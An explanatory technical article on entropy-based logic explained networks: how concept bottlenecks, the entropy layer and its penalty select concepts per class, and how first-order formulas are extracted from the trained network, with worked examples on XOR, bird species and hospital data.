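# Entropy-based logic explained networks: reading first-order rules from a classifier over concepts

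## What is a logic explained network, and what is it for?

A logic explained network (LEN) is a neural network that classifies things by named properties a person can understand, and gives a logical formula for each class listing the combinations of properties that go with it. It might use properties such as "has a black bill" to identify a bird's species, or properties such as "has had a stroke" to predict whether a patient will recover or die. LENs belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine learning models intelligible to people. Most of the work on them comes from one group of researchers in Siena, Florence and Cambridge. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general framework. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents the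 entropy-based LEN, a version designed so that each class depends on its own small set of properties.

### From image to concepts to species

To identify a bird, an ordinary image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a species, with no named attributes in between. Barbiero and colleagues split the job between two networks. The first estimates attributes from the photograph, such as belly colour, bill shape and wing pattern. The second picks the species using only those estimates.

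Each named attribute is a concept. Its concept score is the image network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly it is present, and the concept counts as true if the score is at least 0.5. The image network is a function g from the pixel space X to the concept space C = [0,1]ᵏ, where k is the number of concepts. A second network, the label head, is a function f from C to the set of classes Y. Researchers call this arrangement a concept bottleneck because the label head receives information about the image only through the concept scores.

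Hospital records and other tables often need no image network because their columns already have names. It is enough to rescale the values to between 0 and 1 or group them into categories.

The LEN is the label head, so the formula describes only f, not the image network before it. If the image network mistakes a shadow for a black belly, the formula will still include "black belly" and look sensible. Somebody also has to supply the concepts. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, name the need for symbolic inputs and outputs as the framework's main limitation, since image problems may require people to annotate attributes by hand first.

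### Why a ranking is not enough

Many explanation methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, score each input by how much it matters to a prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one example and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP estimates each input's contribution by removing inputs in turn. Both list the important features but don't show how the network combines them.

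Take the bobolink, a North American songbird. Barbiero and colleagues extracted this formula for it:

bobolink ↔ black belly ∧ ¬grey upper tail ∧ ¬black upper tail

The sign ∧ means AND, ¬ means NOT, and ↔ means "if and only if". The formula negates "black upper tail". A ranking of the concepts behind this class would include that concept without the negation, and a reader would reasonably conclude that bobolinks have black tails.

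A signed score, which marks whether a concept is evidence for or against the class, would fix the bobolink example but not exclusive or (XOR), where the class holds when exactly one of two concepts is present. Each concept is then evidence for the class if the other is absent and against it if the other is present, so neither sign is right. A formula can express XOR as (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁), where ∨ means OR. This is also the demonstration example in the software library.

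A formula is also something one can run. Given a set of new photographs, anyone can apply it as a small classifier and count how often it agrees with the true labels, or with the network. A list of important features permits no such test, at least not directly. And a formula can expose a fault in the data: Ciravegna and colleagues give the illustration "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf", which would show at a glance that a network had learned the scenery in wolf photographs and not the animal. (This is an invented example, not a finding.)

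Decision trees and rule lists also produce rules, without a neural network. The argument for using a LEN instead is that it is more accurate. Ciravegna and colleagues hold that the decision functions of trees and rule lists are often not smooth, which makes them sensitive to shifts in the data and worse at generalizing to new cases. If the LEN's advantage were absent or tiny, there would be little reason to use one.

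### Formulas for one example and for a class

An example-level formula explains a single prediction. It joins the relevant concepts with AND, putting NOT before any that are false for the example. A class-level formula explains the whole class by joining example-level formulas with OR.

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of people. For a photograph of a face the explanation might be nose ∧ lips; for one taken from behind, feet ∧ hair ∧ ears. Together they give

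(nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human

The left-hand side is an OR of ANDs, called disjunctive normal form (DNF). Any function of true/false inputs has a DNF, so restricting explanations to this form doesn't limit what they can express, but it can make them much longer. Standard algorithms shorten such formulas without changing their meaning. For example, they reduce (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) to nose.

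With →, the left side is enough to establish the right side, but there may be other humans whom neither bracket covers. With ↔, the formula must cover every case and admit no others. Class-level formulas from LENs usually use ↔. "Yellow-headed blackbird ↔ yellow forehead ∧ primary colour black" therefore means that the network puts a bird in that class if and only if it has both features. The formula describes the network's output and may not hold for actual blackbirds.

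The literature describes these formulas as first-order logic, the branch of logic with quantifiers such as "for all x". The term slightly overstates what the formulas can express, because each has only one quantifier in front ("for every image x") and every concept applies to that one x, so the formulas never relate two objects. They can be read as plain combinations of true and false statements without losing any meaning, and the papers mostly omit the quantifier when they print a rule.

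### The ψ network

Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) began this line of work with *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation*, in which they trained networks to find regularities among the outputs of other classifiers and then wrote those regularities as formulas. Later that year, in *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) extended the idea and let the user choose what kind of formula to ask for. The design is called a ψ (psi) network.

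Its guiding idea is that every neuron should be readable. Each neuron has a sigmoid activation, which squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, so that rounding the output gives true or false. Listing the rounded output for each combination of true and false inputs gives a truth table, which can be turned into a formula. Substituting the formulas of lower neurons into those of higher ones then gives a formula for the network's output.

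The table for a neuron with q inputs has 2^q rows, or four for two inputs and about a million for twenty, so the ψ network has to keep q very small. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, pushes many weights in every layer towards zero. After training, a pruning procedure removes each neuron's weakest connection, trains the network for a few more rounds so that the remaining weights can adjust, and repeats this until every neuron has exactly q inputs. Ciravegna and colleagues set q to 2 in their 2020 experiments.

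In their example, a hidden neuron h₃ receives two scores, f₂ and f₃. It outputs 0.0 when both are absent, 0.8 when only f₃ is present, 0.6 when only f₂ is present and 1.0 when both are. These values round to 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the truth table of f₂ ∨ f₃. The output neuron also has a second input, but after rounding, the neuron is on exactly when h₃ is off, so its formula is ¬(f₂ ∨ f₃), or ¬f₂ ∧ ¬f₃. One entry in the output neuron's table was rounded from 0.4 to 0. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, a later overview of the whole family, that such errors add up from layer to layer.

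The user's choice of formula enters through the loss. Suppose the class to explain is "bicycle". One version of the loss penalizes the network only where the bicycle score exceeds the score of the explanation, which yields a necessary condition: whatever is a bicycle must satisfy the formula. Another version penalizes any difference between the two scores, in either direction, and so aims at a formula that holds for bicycles and only for bicycles. On PASCAL-Part, a set of about 10,000 photographs with labels for objects and their parts, the weaker version produced

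bicycle → saddle ∨ handlebar

and the stronger one

bicycle ↔ (chainwheel ∧ ¬cow ∧ handlebar) ∨ (chainwheel ∧ ¬cow ∧ saddle)

The rule for a bicycle includes the absence of a cow, which isn't part of anyone's idea of a bicycle. The term may have helped on some photographs, or it may be there because each neuron had to keep two inputs whether or not both were useful. The formula alone can't settle which, which is a reason to be cautious about reading any of these rules as knowledge about the world.

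The ψ network is the most transparent logic explained network, since a reader can inspect it neuron by neuron. But the constraints that make it transparent also limit its capacity. Barbiero and colleagues judge that they hurt its classification accuracy so much that ordinary decision trees are more attractive.

### What the later designs relaxed

In the μ network (mu), one extracts a formula linking concepts to classes from the network as a whole instead of reading individual neurons. To keep the formula small, only the number of concepts entering the network has to be small. Pruning therefore applies only to the weights between the concepts and the first hidden layer, until most concepts have no connection left. The layers above can keep all their connections, which restores much of the lost capacity. However, pruning at the input leaves all classes with the same set of concepts. The overview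 by Ciravegna and colleagues calls it quite unlikely that every class would depend on the same concepts. This is even less likely for birds, since a yellow forehead is most of what one needs to identify a yellow-headed blackbird but doesn't help tell one cormorant from another.

The ReLU network leaves the trained network completely intact. Its hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive input on unchanged and put out zero otherwise. For any particular example some neurons are on and the rest are off. If one ignores those that are off, what remains is a chain of linear steps, and a chain of linear steps collapses into a single one:

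f(x) = σ(Ŵ⁽ˣ⁾x + b̂⁽ˣ⁾)

Here σ is the output activation, and the weights Ŵ and offsets b̂ have the superscript x because they differ between examples that activate different neurons. The concepts with non-zero weight in Ŵ⁽ˣ⁾ are relevant to that example. This pruning happens only when someone wants an explanation, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. It also gives little insight into the model in general, because the next example may have different weights and relevant concepts. A mild L1 penalty during training makes the network more likely to handle similar examples in similar ways, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

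The entropy-based network goes back to selecting concepts at the input, as in the μ network, but its first layer has a separate set of weights for each class. A penalty on the entropy of those weights (a measure of how evenly they spread over the concepts) pushes each class's weights to concentrate on a few concepts, so the cormorants and the blackbird can each have their own short list. Barbiero and colleagues dropped weight pruning, the L1 penalty on every layer and the requirement of sigmoids throughout, and used ReLUs in the hidden layers. The 2023 overview still lists the network under pruning, but the 2021 design scales unhelpful concepts down towards zero without removing them.

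The entropy-based network appeared as a preprint in June 2021 and at AAAI, one of the main artificial intelligence conferences, in 2022. It improves in some respects on the ψ, μ and ReLU networks, but the preprint that grouped those networks under the name LEN came out in August 2021, two months after the entropy-based preprint.

### Classifying, or imitating another classifier

A LEN can do the classifying itself. In that case its designers train it on the true labels, with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the formula is an account of the model that makes the decision. Alternatively they can take some other classifier b, whose workings are opaque, and train the LEN to reproduce its outputs. The change in the mathematics is small: b(x) takes the place of the true label y in the loss. (With no labels at all, a LEN can also group similar examples into clusters and describe each cluster by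 a formula.)

Whether the LEN is the classifier or imitates b affects the formula's value as an explanation more than it affects the mathematics. When the LEN is the classifier, the explanation can be wrong only if the formula doesn't match the LEN. When the LEN imitates b, the explanation can also be wrong because the LEN doesn't match b. A formula could therefore fit its LEN perfectly and still misdescribe the system that a hospital actually uses.

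The ψ network of 2020 was first used to imitate another network. It took that network's class scores as inputs, and the two were trained together. To explain the class "bicycle", it received the scores for all the other labels, with the bicycle score set to zero so that it could not simply copy the answer. Barbiero and colleagues later used it as a classifier in its own right, with three or four inputs per neuron, and compared the entropy-based network against it. They note that its designers did not originally intend this use. The comparison isn't exactly unfair, but a weak score for the ψ network there partly reflects the change of use.

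### The four datasets

The main results for entropy-based networks rest on four classification problems.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Where the concept scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | patient recovers or dies | 90 | hospital records, cut into categories |
| V-Dem | electoral democracy or not | 82 | a network that predicts them from 483 finer indicators |
| MNIST parity | even or odd | 10 | an image network |
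| CUB | 200 bird species | 108 | an image network |

MIMIC-II is a public intensive care database with 32,536 patients and 40,426 admissions. Barbiero and colleagues removed free text, measurements over time and any record with missing values. They also divided continuous quantities into ranges, so that age became concepts such as "age high" and "age normal". Without measurements over time, no formula over the resulting 90 concepts can express whether a patient has improved or worsened since yesterday, which a doctor would want to know.

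The rules from this dataset also show that each class gets its formula independently of the others, so a patient can satisfy both formulas or neither, even though the two classes are mutually exclusive. In one run, the formula for recovery was no liver impairment, no stroke and no cancer. The formula for non-recovery was cancer, or high age together with a first-day intravenous value outside the normal band. An old patient with an abnormal first-day value and none of the three conditions satisfies both formulas. A younger patient with a stroke and no cancer satisfies neither.

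V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) covers 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. Its 483 low-level indicators record things like media bias or bans on parties, and its 82 mid-level indices summarize matters such as freedom of expression. One network predicts the indices from the indicators, and a second, the LEN, uses the indices to predict whether a country is an electoral democracy. The formulas use only the indices. One of them makes electoral democracy equivalent to the combination of free and fair elections, elected officials and civil society participation. The rule is sensible, but V-Dem builds its own measure of electoral democracy partly from indices like these, so the network may well be recovering part of the definition rather than finding something new.

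MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The concepts are the ten digits. The image network recognizes which digit is in the picture, and the label head classifies it as even or odd. The label head's task is trivial, but it is included because we know in advance that a correct formula for "even" must pick out 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is annotated for 312 attributes, but the annotations are noisy, so Barbiero and colleagues counted an attribute as present for a species if it was present in at least half of that species' photographs. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 108.

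After the cleaning, each species has one fixed attribute profile, so every photograph of the species carries the same concept labels. The male red-winged blackbird is black with red shoulders and the female is streaky brown, but their labels are identical. Of the 2¹⁰⁸ possible combinations of 108 true/false attributes, at most 200 occur in the labels. If the image network made no mistakes, the label head would only have to match its input to one of these known profiles. Any variation within a species in that input comes from the image network, not the labels. Similarly, a formula for one species only has to separate its profile from 199 others, and a few attributes can be enough. The entire rule for the olive-sided flycatcher is a belly that is both grey and white. Short formulas can therefore achieve high scores on CUB more easily than they could if the labels varied within a species.

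## How does the entropy layer choose concepts for each class?

The rule for the olive-sided flycatcher uses two of CUB's 108 concepts. The network selects those two in its first layer, the entropy layer, which uses each class's weights to calculate how much each concept matters to that class. The layer recalculates this ranking from its current weights every time it runs, so training the weights also trains the ranking.

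### From concept scores to hidden neurons

Take one class, the yellow-headed blackbird, and suppose that there are only three concepts and only two neurons in the first hidden layer. The numbers are invented, but the equations are those of Barbiero and colleagues. Each concept has one weight for each neuron:

| Concept | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow forehead | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
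| black primary colour | 1.5 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| striped wing | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The last column is the L1 norm of the weights leaving the concept, which is the sum of their absolute values:

γⱼ = Σₕ |Wₕⱼ|

Here Wₕⱼ is the weight from concept j to neuron h. γ does not depend on the signs of these weights, so it measures how strongly a concept affects the hidden neurons but not the direction of the effect. A concept that counts against the class can therefore rank as high as one that counts for it. The truth table, built after training, determines whether a concept appears with a NOT in the formula.

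A softmax then turns the γ values into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The temperature τ is a positive number that the user sets before training. A low τ gives the concept with the largest γ a share close to 1, and a high τ makes the shares nearly equal. At τ = 0.7, the three shares are about 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03.

These shares would make poor multipliers. With 108 concepts of equal weight, each share would be below 0.01, and multiplying the concept scores by it would nearly wipe out the input. The layer therefore divides every share by the largest one, which gives the relevance score:

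α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / maxₗ αₗ

The relevance scores in the example are about 1, 0.75 and 0.06. The layer multiplies each concept score by its relevance score. If the image network gives a photograph the scores 0.9 for yellow forehead, 0.8 for black primary colour and 0.3 for striped wing, the products are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.02. The last step is an ordinary linear map:

h = W(α̃ ⊙ c) + b

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, c is the list of concept scores and b is the list of offsets. With offsets of zero, the two hidden neurons receive about 2.7 and −1.7. A ReLU keeps the 2.7 and turns the −1.7 into zero. The rest of the network is standard.

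The weights W enter this calculation through both α̃ and the linear map, so a weak concept is reduced twice. By γ alone, yellow forehead is three times as strong as striped wing, but after multiplication by α̃ it is about fifty times as strong.

### Which concepts pass the cut-off

A formula must either include a concept or leave it out, so Barbiero and colleagues build the truth table for each class from only the concepts with a relevance score of at least 0.5. A separate threshold, also 0.5, determines whether a concept counts as true or false for a given example.

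One can write the rule in terms of γ. The sum at the bottom of the softmax is the same for every concept, so it cancels when the layer divides by the largest share:

α̃ⱼ = exp(−(γₘₐₓ − γⱼ)/τ)

This is at least ½ exactly when

γₘₐₓ − γⱼ ≤ τ ln 2

So the layer keeps a concept if its γ is within τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, of the largest γ for that class. At τ = 0.7 the margin is 0.49, so the layer keeps black primary colour, which is 0.2 below yellow forehead, but drops striped wing, which is 2.0 below. At τ = 5 the margin is 3.47, so it keeps all three concepts, with relevance scores of 1, 0.96 and 0.67. With these weights, it would keep only yellow forehead at any τ below 0.29 and all three concepts at any τ above 2.89. PyTorch Explain's documentation page *Logic layers* gives the library's default τ as 0.6, which makes the margin 0.42.

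The concept with the largest γ always has a relevance score of 1, so every class keeps at least one concept, even a class that the network can't predict at all. A score of 1 means that the concept ranks highest for its class, and it can't be compared with a score of 1 for another class. The layer also has no upper limit on how many concepts it keeps. If all 108 had the same γ, it would keep them all.

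The value of τ does not directly control the number of concepts. The calculation above changes τ while holding the weights fixed, but in practice the user chooses τ before the network learns its weights. Training with a high τ can spread the γ values further apart, so the wider margin may let in no more concepts than before.

The μ network has a similar rule. Ciravegna and colleagues also summarize each concept by a norm of its outgoing weights (the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares), divide by the largest norm, and drop any concept that falls below 0.5. This condition is on the ratio of two norms, so multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which concepts are kept. The entropy layer's condition is on a difference, which grows with the weights. If every weight in the example is multiplied by three, the gap between yellow forehead and black primary colour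 grows from 0.2 to 0.6. That is more than 0.49, so black primary colour drops out of the formula, although its γ is still 93% of yellow forehead's.

The entropy layer does not remove any connections, so a concept missing from the formula can still slightly influence the prediction. This is one reason the formula and the network may give different results.

### Why each class needs its own weights

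If all classes shared one weight matrix in the first layer, each concept would have a single γ, so all classes would share one list of concepts, as in the μ network. To tell apart the 200 species in the CUB data, that list would need at least eight concepts, because seven true/false concepts allow only 2⁷ = 128 different profiles. It would probably need a good many more, because real attributes don't each divide the species in half. The flycatcher needs only two concepts to set it apart from the other 199 species, so it would start with at least six it doesn't need.

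For the μ network, Ciravegna and colleagues avoid this by training a separate small network to answer a yes-or-no question for each class. The entropy layer does much the same inside a single model, giving each class i its own matrix Wⁱ and its own γⁱ, αⁱ and α̃ⁱ. The softmax runs over the concepts within one class, so a large share for "yellow forehead" in the blackbird's list doesn't reduce the share of any concept in the flycatcher's.

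Using a separate weight matrix for each class makes the first layer larger. With ten hidden neurons and 108 concepts, a shared matrix would have 1,080 weights, while 200 separate matrices have 216,000, which is still small for a neural network.

The classes can share the layers after the entropy layer. In Barbiero and colleagues' code example in *PyTorch, Explain!*, the entropy layer has ten hidden neurons for each of two classes, and the linear layers after it end in a single output. These linear layers process each class's ten values separately, using the same weights, and produce one score per class. In this design, all the differences between the classes have to come from the entropy layer.

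### The loss

Nothing so far forces the γ values apart. A network could give all its concepts similar weights, and they would all pass the cut-off. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ H(αⁱ), where H(αⁱ) = −Σⱼ αⱼⁱ ln αⱼⁱ

The cross-entropy term measures how badly the network classifies. H is the entropy of the shares for class i. It is zero when one concept has the whole share, and it reaches its maximum, ln k for k concepts, when all shares are equal. The penalty uses α rather than α̃ because entropy is defined for numbers that add up to 1. For the three bird concepts, the maximum is 1.10. The entropy is about 0.80 at τ = 0.7 and 1.08 at τ = 5, where all three concepts pass. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy term.

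One can work out what the penalty does to each concept by differentiating:

∂H/∂γⱼ = −(αⱼ/τ)(ln αⱼ + H)

Training moves γ in the direction that lowers the loss, so the penalty pushes a concept's γ up if its share is greater than e⁻ᴴ and down if it is smaller. In the example, e⁻ᴴ is about 0.45. The penalty therefore raises γ for yellow forehead, which has a share of 0.55, and lowers it for the other two concepts, including black primary colour, which has a share of 0.42.

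So the penalty works against a concept that the network may need. On its own, the penalty would reduce every class to one concept. The cross-entropy keeps black primary colour in the list, because if the network starts to confuse the blackbird with other birds that have yellow foreheads, the classification loss rises and pushes the weights back up. A second or third concept stays in the list only if it lowers the classification loss by more than λ times the entropy it adds.

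The penalty is a sum over classes, so the same λ can have a different effect on different datasets. In V-Dem, with 82 concepts and two classes, the entropies add up to at most 2 × ln 82, or 8.8. In CUB, with 108 concepts and 200 classes, they add up to at most 200 × ln 108, or 936. With the same λ, the penalty can therefore add about a hundred times as much to the loss on CUB as on V-Dem.

### How the entropy penalty differs from L1

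The L1 penalty of the older logic explained networks, applied to the first layer, equals λ times the sum of all the γ values. Both penalties can make a network rely on fewer concepts, but they depend very differently on the size of the weights. In the table, all the weights of the three bird concepts are multiplied by a common factor, with τ = 0.7.

| Factor | γ | L1 norm | Entropy | Relevance scores | Concepts kept |
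|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.5, 1.4, 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.97 | 1, 0.87, 0.24 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.0, 2.8, 1.0 | 6.8 | 0.80 | 1, 0.75, 0.06 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.0, 5.6, 2.0 | 13.6 | 0.67 | 1, 0.56, 0.003 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.0, 8.4, 3.0 | 20.4 | 0.61 | 1, 0.42, 0.0002 | 1 |

Unlike an L1 penalty, which favors small weights, the entropy penalty favors contrast between concepts. Doubling every weight doubles the L1 norm but lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.67, and halving the weights has the opposite effect on both. The entropy changes because the softmax depends only on the differences between the γ values, divided by τ, and multiplying the weights by a common factor scales those differences. Doubling the weights therefore has the same effect on the shares as halving τ. Adding 10 to each γ would raise the L1 norm from 6.8 to 36.8 but leave the shares and the entropy unchanged.

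This helps accuracy because the entropy penalty lets the most important concept have weights as large as the task requires. An L1 penalty shrinks the weights of useful and useless concepts alike.

It also lets the network lower the entropy by rescaling its weights. Suppose the network doubles its first-layer weights and offsets and halves the weights of the next layer. A ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output, so the two changes cancel, and the network computes the same function as before except for the shift in relevance scores. The score for black primary colour falls from 0.75 to 0.56, and the entropy falls. Part of a drop in entropy may therefore come from rescaling the layers, even if no concept has become less necessary. How far this can go depends on the optimizer. The code example in *PyTorch, Explain!* uses AdamW, which by default shrinks all weights slightly at every step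 and so works against unlimited growth.

Scaling the weights can't separate concepts that are exactly tied. If a class is the XOR of two concepts and the network gives them the same γ, the entropy stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 no matter how large the weights grow. To lower it, the network has to make the two γ values unequal, which at some point will hurt the classification because XOR can't be computed from one concept.

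The two penalties also treat weak concepts differently. L1 pushes every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. The entropy penalty pushes a concept less as its share shrinks, because the derivative contains the factor αⱼ. Once striped wing is far enough behind, the penalty barely affects it. Its weights can then stay well above zero, but its low relevance score keeps its influence on the prediction small.

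Barbiero and colleagues set up a toy comparison to separate the effect of the layer from that of the penalty. They trained three models:

- a plain linear layer with an L1 penalty
- an entropy layer with an L1 penalty
- an entropy layer with the entropy penalty

The two target functions are XOR and OR. The printed formula for the OR target contains an AND sign, but the truth table given with it is for OR. This error doesn't affect which concepts a model should select, because AND and OR both depend on all of their inputs, but anyone checking the extracted formulas should use the truth table.

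The design is good because comparing the two L1 models isolates the effect of the layer, and comparing the two models with an entropy layer isolates the effect of the choice of penalty. The toy targets also have known answers, so one can check directly whether a model picked the right concepts. But they are far easier than the real datasets, where dozens of concepts overlap and several different short lists of concepts might work almost equally well. All three models also have a penalty, so the comparison doesn't test an entropy layer without one.

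### How much does the penalty contribute?

Barbiero and colleagues used values of λ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ across the four datasets. The XOR example in their software paper uses 10⁻⁵.

They also tested a grid of settings on V-Dem, with τ from 4 to 6 and λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. The average number of terms per formula ranged from 1.6 to 3.3, while the network's accuracy stayed at about 94 to 95%. This is reassuring for users because the results don't depend on finding one particular λ, and a three-term formula is about as easy to read as a two-term one.

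It is harder to tell whether the penalty is what keeps the formulas short. They were also short on V-Dem, where λ was 10⁻⁶ and the penalty could add at most 0.000009 to the loss. A classifier that is right 95% of the time typically has a cross-entropy of around 0.1, more than ten thousand times as large. Such a small penalty can still matter, because training may reach a region where many sets of weights classify about equally well, and a slight push towards lower entropy could affect which of them training settles on. But the penalty may also do almost nothing at such values, and something else may keep the formulas short.

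The layer itself could plausibly concentrate the weights on a few concepts, even with λ set to zero. During training, the correction to a weight in the linear map is proportional to the input that passed through it, and that input has already been multiplied by α̃. For striped wing, at a relevance score of 0.06, this part of the correction is 6% of what it would be in a plain layer. If a concept's score drops early, its weights therefore change slowly and its score tends to stay low, while the weights of the top-scoring concept change at full speed. A further correction through α̃ itself can work in either direction. The data may also contribute. If two or three V-Dem indices are enough to identify an electoral democracy, the network doesn't need to spread its weights over all 82.

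A run with λ = 0 would distinguish these explanations, but the grid doesn't include one. If formulas grew much longer in that run, the penalty would be what keeps them short. The softmax and the rescaling would be mostly responsible if formulas stayed at two or three terms, and "entropy-based" would then be a slightly misleading name for the method. A run on V-Dem alone wouldn't settle the question for the other datasets, because V-Dem's high temperatures give a wide margin of 2.8 to 4.2 in γ, and the penalty may matter more or less when the margin is narrow.

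A later system, GLGExplainer, keeps the entropy layer but drops the entropy penalty. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) introduced it to explain graph neural networks, which classify things such as molecules from the connections between their parts. GLGExplainer groups the fragments that mattered to individual predictions into a handful of learned concepts, then trains an entropy-based LEN on those concepts to imitate the graph network. Its designers removed the penalty on the grounds that their architecture already assigns each fragment to a single concept.

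The system works without the penalty. Over five runs, the LEN's predictions matched the graph network's on 81 to 96% of test cases, depending on the dataset. But the LEN had only two to six concepts to choose from, compared with 82 in V-Dem and 108 in CUB, so a penalty would have had little to remove. On a synthetic dataset with six concepts, the raw formula for one class still had nine clauses. It might have been shorter with the penalty, but the experiments don't include that comparison.

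They do include a test of a different entropy loss, which acted on each example's concept scores to make each fragment belong clearly to one concept. This loss did worse than simply forcing each fragment into its nearest concept. Because it did not act on the weights the layer gives to concepts for a class, the test doesn't show whether the entropy layer needs its penalty to choose among concepts.

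## How is a formula read off the trained network?

The entropy layer gives each class a short list of concepts. To turn that list into a formula, Barbiero and colleagues run data through the trained network and record its outputs. The formula therefore summarizes how the network behaved on those particular samples, and running other data through the same network can yield a different formula.

### The algorithm

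For one class, the steps are:

1. Run every sample's concept scores through the network and record the output for the class.
2. Turn each concept score and each output into true or false, with 0.5 as the threshold.
3. Delete the column of every concept whose relevance score α̃ for the class is below 0.5.
4. Stack the remaining columns, together with the output column, into an empirical truth table.
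5. For each row with a true output, write a minterm: join the concepts with AND and put NOT before the false ones.
6. Count how many samples each distinct minterm covers (its support) and sort the minterms from most to least.
7. Start with the first minterm and add the next ones with OR for as long as this improves accuracy on validation data, a set of samples held back for such checks.
8. Shorten the result with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which merges terms without changing the formula's meaning.

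If m concepts remain after step 3, the minterm for a sample c is

φ_c = c̃₁ ∧ c̃₂ ∧ … ∧ c̃ₘ

where c̃ⱼ is concept j or its negation, as in step 5. Joining the minterms of all samples in O, the set of samples with a true output, gives the class-level formula before any ranking or shortening:

φ = ⋁ φ_c, for all c in O

The procedure also works for part of a class, since Ciravegna and colleagues define it for any subset of O. For example, one could extract a formula from only the photographs that the network wrongly assigned to a species, to see what they have in common.

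### XOR, step by step

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the extraction on two samples, with scores (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3), using a network that has learned XOR. The table below adds three invented samples and a third concept unrelated to the class. In this extended example, the three concepts have relevance scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Sample | Scores | True/false | Without x₃ | Output | Minterm |
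|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ |
| B | 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ |
| C | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ |
| D | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | none |
| E | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | none |

The minterm ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ covers two samples and x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ covers one, so ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ comes first. If the validation data contain each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ once, this minterm alone is right on three of the four. Adding the other one raises that to four. Quine-McCluskey can't shorten the result, because it merges two terms only if they differ in a single concept and these differ in both. The final formula is

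(¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂)

The relevance scores are needed to remove the irrelevant concept x₃, because Quine-McCluskey alone would not remove it completely. If x₃ stayed in the table, samples A and C would give the minterms ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, which merge into ¬x₁ ∧ x₂. But sample B would give x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, and no sample has the same values of x₁ and x₂ with x₃ true. The formula would therefore keep ¬x₃ in its second term, as if the class required the absence of x₃.

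In the tutorial for their software library, Barbiero and colleagues run the same problem with 100 dummy features added to the two real ones. The extracted formula is the correct XOR, with 100% accuracy and a complexity of 4, because the complexity measure counts every appearance of a concept and x₁ and x₂ each appear twice. A single dummy that passed the relevance threshold would have appeared in both terms and raised the complexity to 6. But the test is easy because all the dummies are zero in every sample, so none can correlate with the class by chance, as an irrelevant column in hospital data easily could.

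### Ranking and shortening

If step 7 scores formulas by plain accuracy, the order in which it tries the minterms doesn't matter. The minterms for a class all use the same concepts, so no sample can satisfy two of them. Adding a minterm changes the prediction only for the samples that satisfy it, and it improves accuracy exactly when more of those validation samples belong to the class than don't. Deciding on each minterm separately would therefore give the most accurate formula these minterms can form on the validation samples.

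The order in which minterms are tried matters if the procedure stops at the first one that doesn't improve accuracy. A common but ambiguous combination could then keep rarer, perfectly reliable ones out of the formula. A combination that never occurs in the validation data can't improve accuracy, so it is left out even if the network always assigns it to the class.

Ciravegna and colleagues argue that leaving out rare minterms helps, because they may come from outliers and including them leads to a kind of "explanation overfitting". This is reasonable for noisy bird attributes but harder to justify for intensive care patients, where a rare combination of conditions could be a real and important cause of death.

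How much Quine-McCluskey can shorten a formula depends on the table. For example, the MIMIC-II rule for patients who did not recover was cancer, or high age together with an abnormal first-day intravenous value. The rule involves three concepts, so each minterm has three entries. It is true for five of the eight combinations: the four with cancer, and the one without cancer but with high age and an abnormal value. Those five minterms have fifteen entries in total, which merging reduces to three.

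Handwritten digits are a less favourable case. Among the rules that Ciravegna and colleagues print for even digits is one from a ReLU network that uses all ten digits as concepts. It has five terms with ten entries each. The first begins Zero ∧ ¬One ∧ ¬Two and continues through ¬Nine, and the others do the same for two, four, six and eight. Any two of these terms differ in two places, so none of them merge, and the formula stays at fifty entries. The μ network kept only the odd digits and produced

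Even ↔ ¬One ∧ ¬Three ∧ ¬Five ∧ ¬Seven ∧ ¬Nine

So most of the shortening has to happen when the network selects its concepts, before Quine-McCluskey runs.

### Settings in the software

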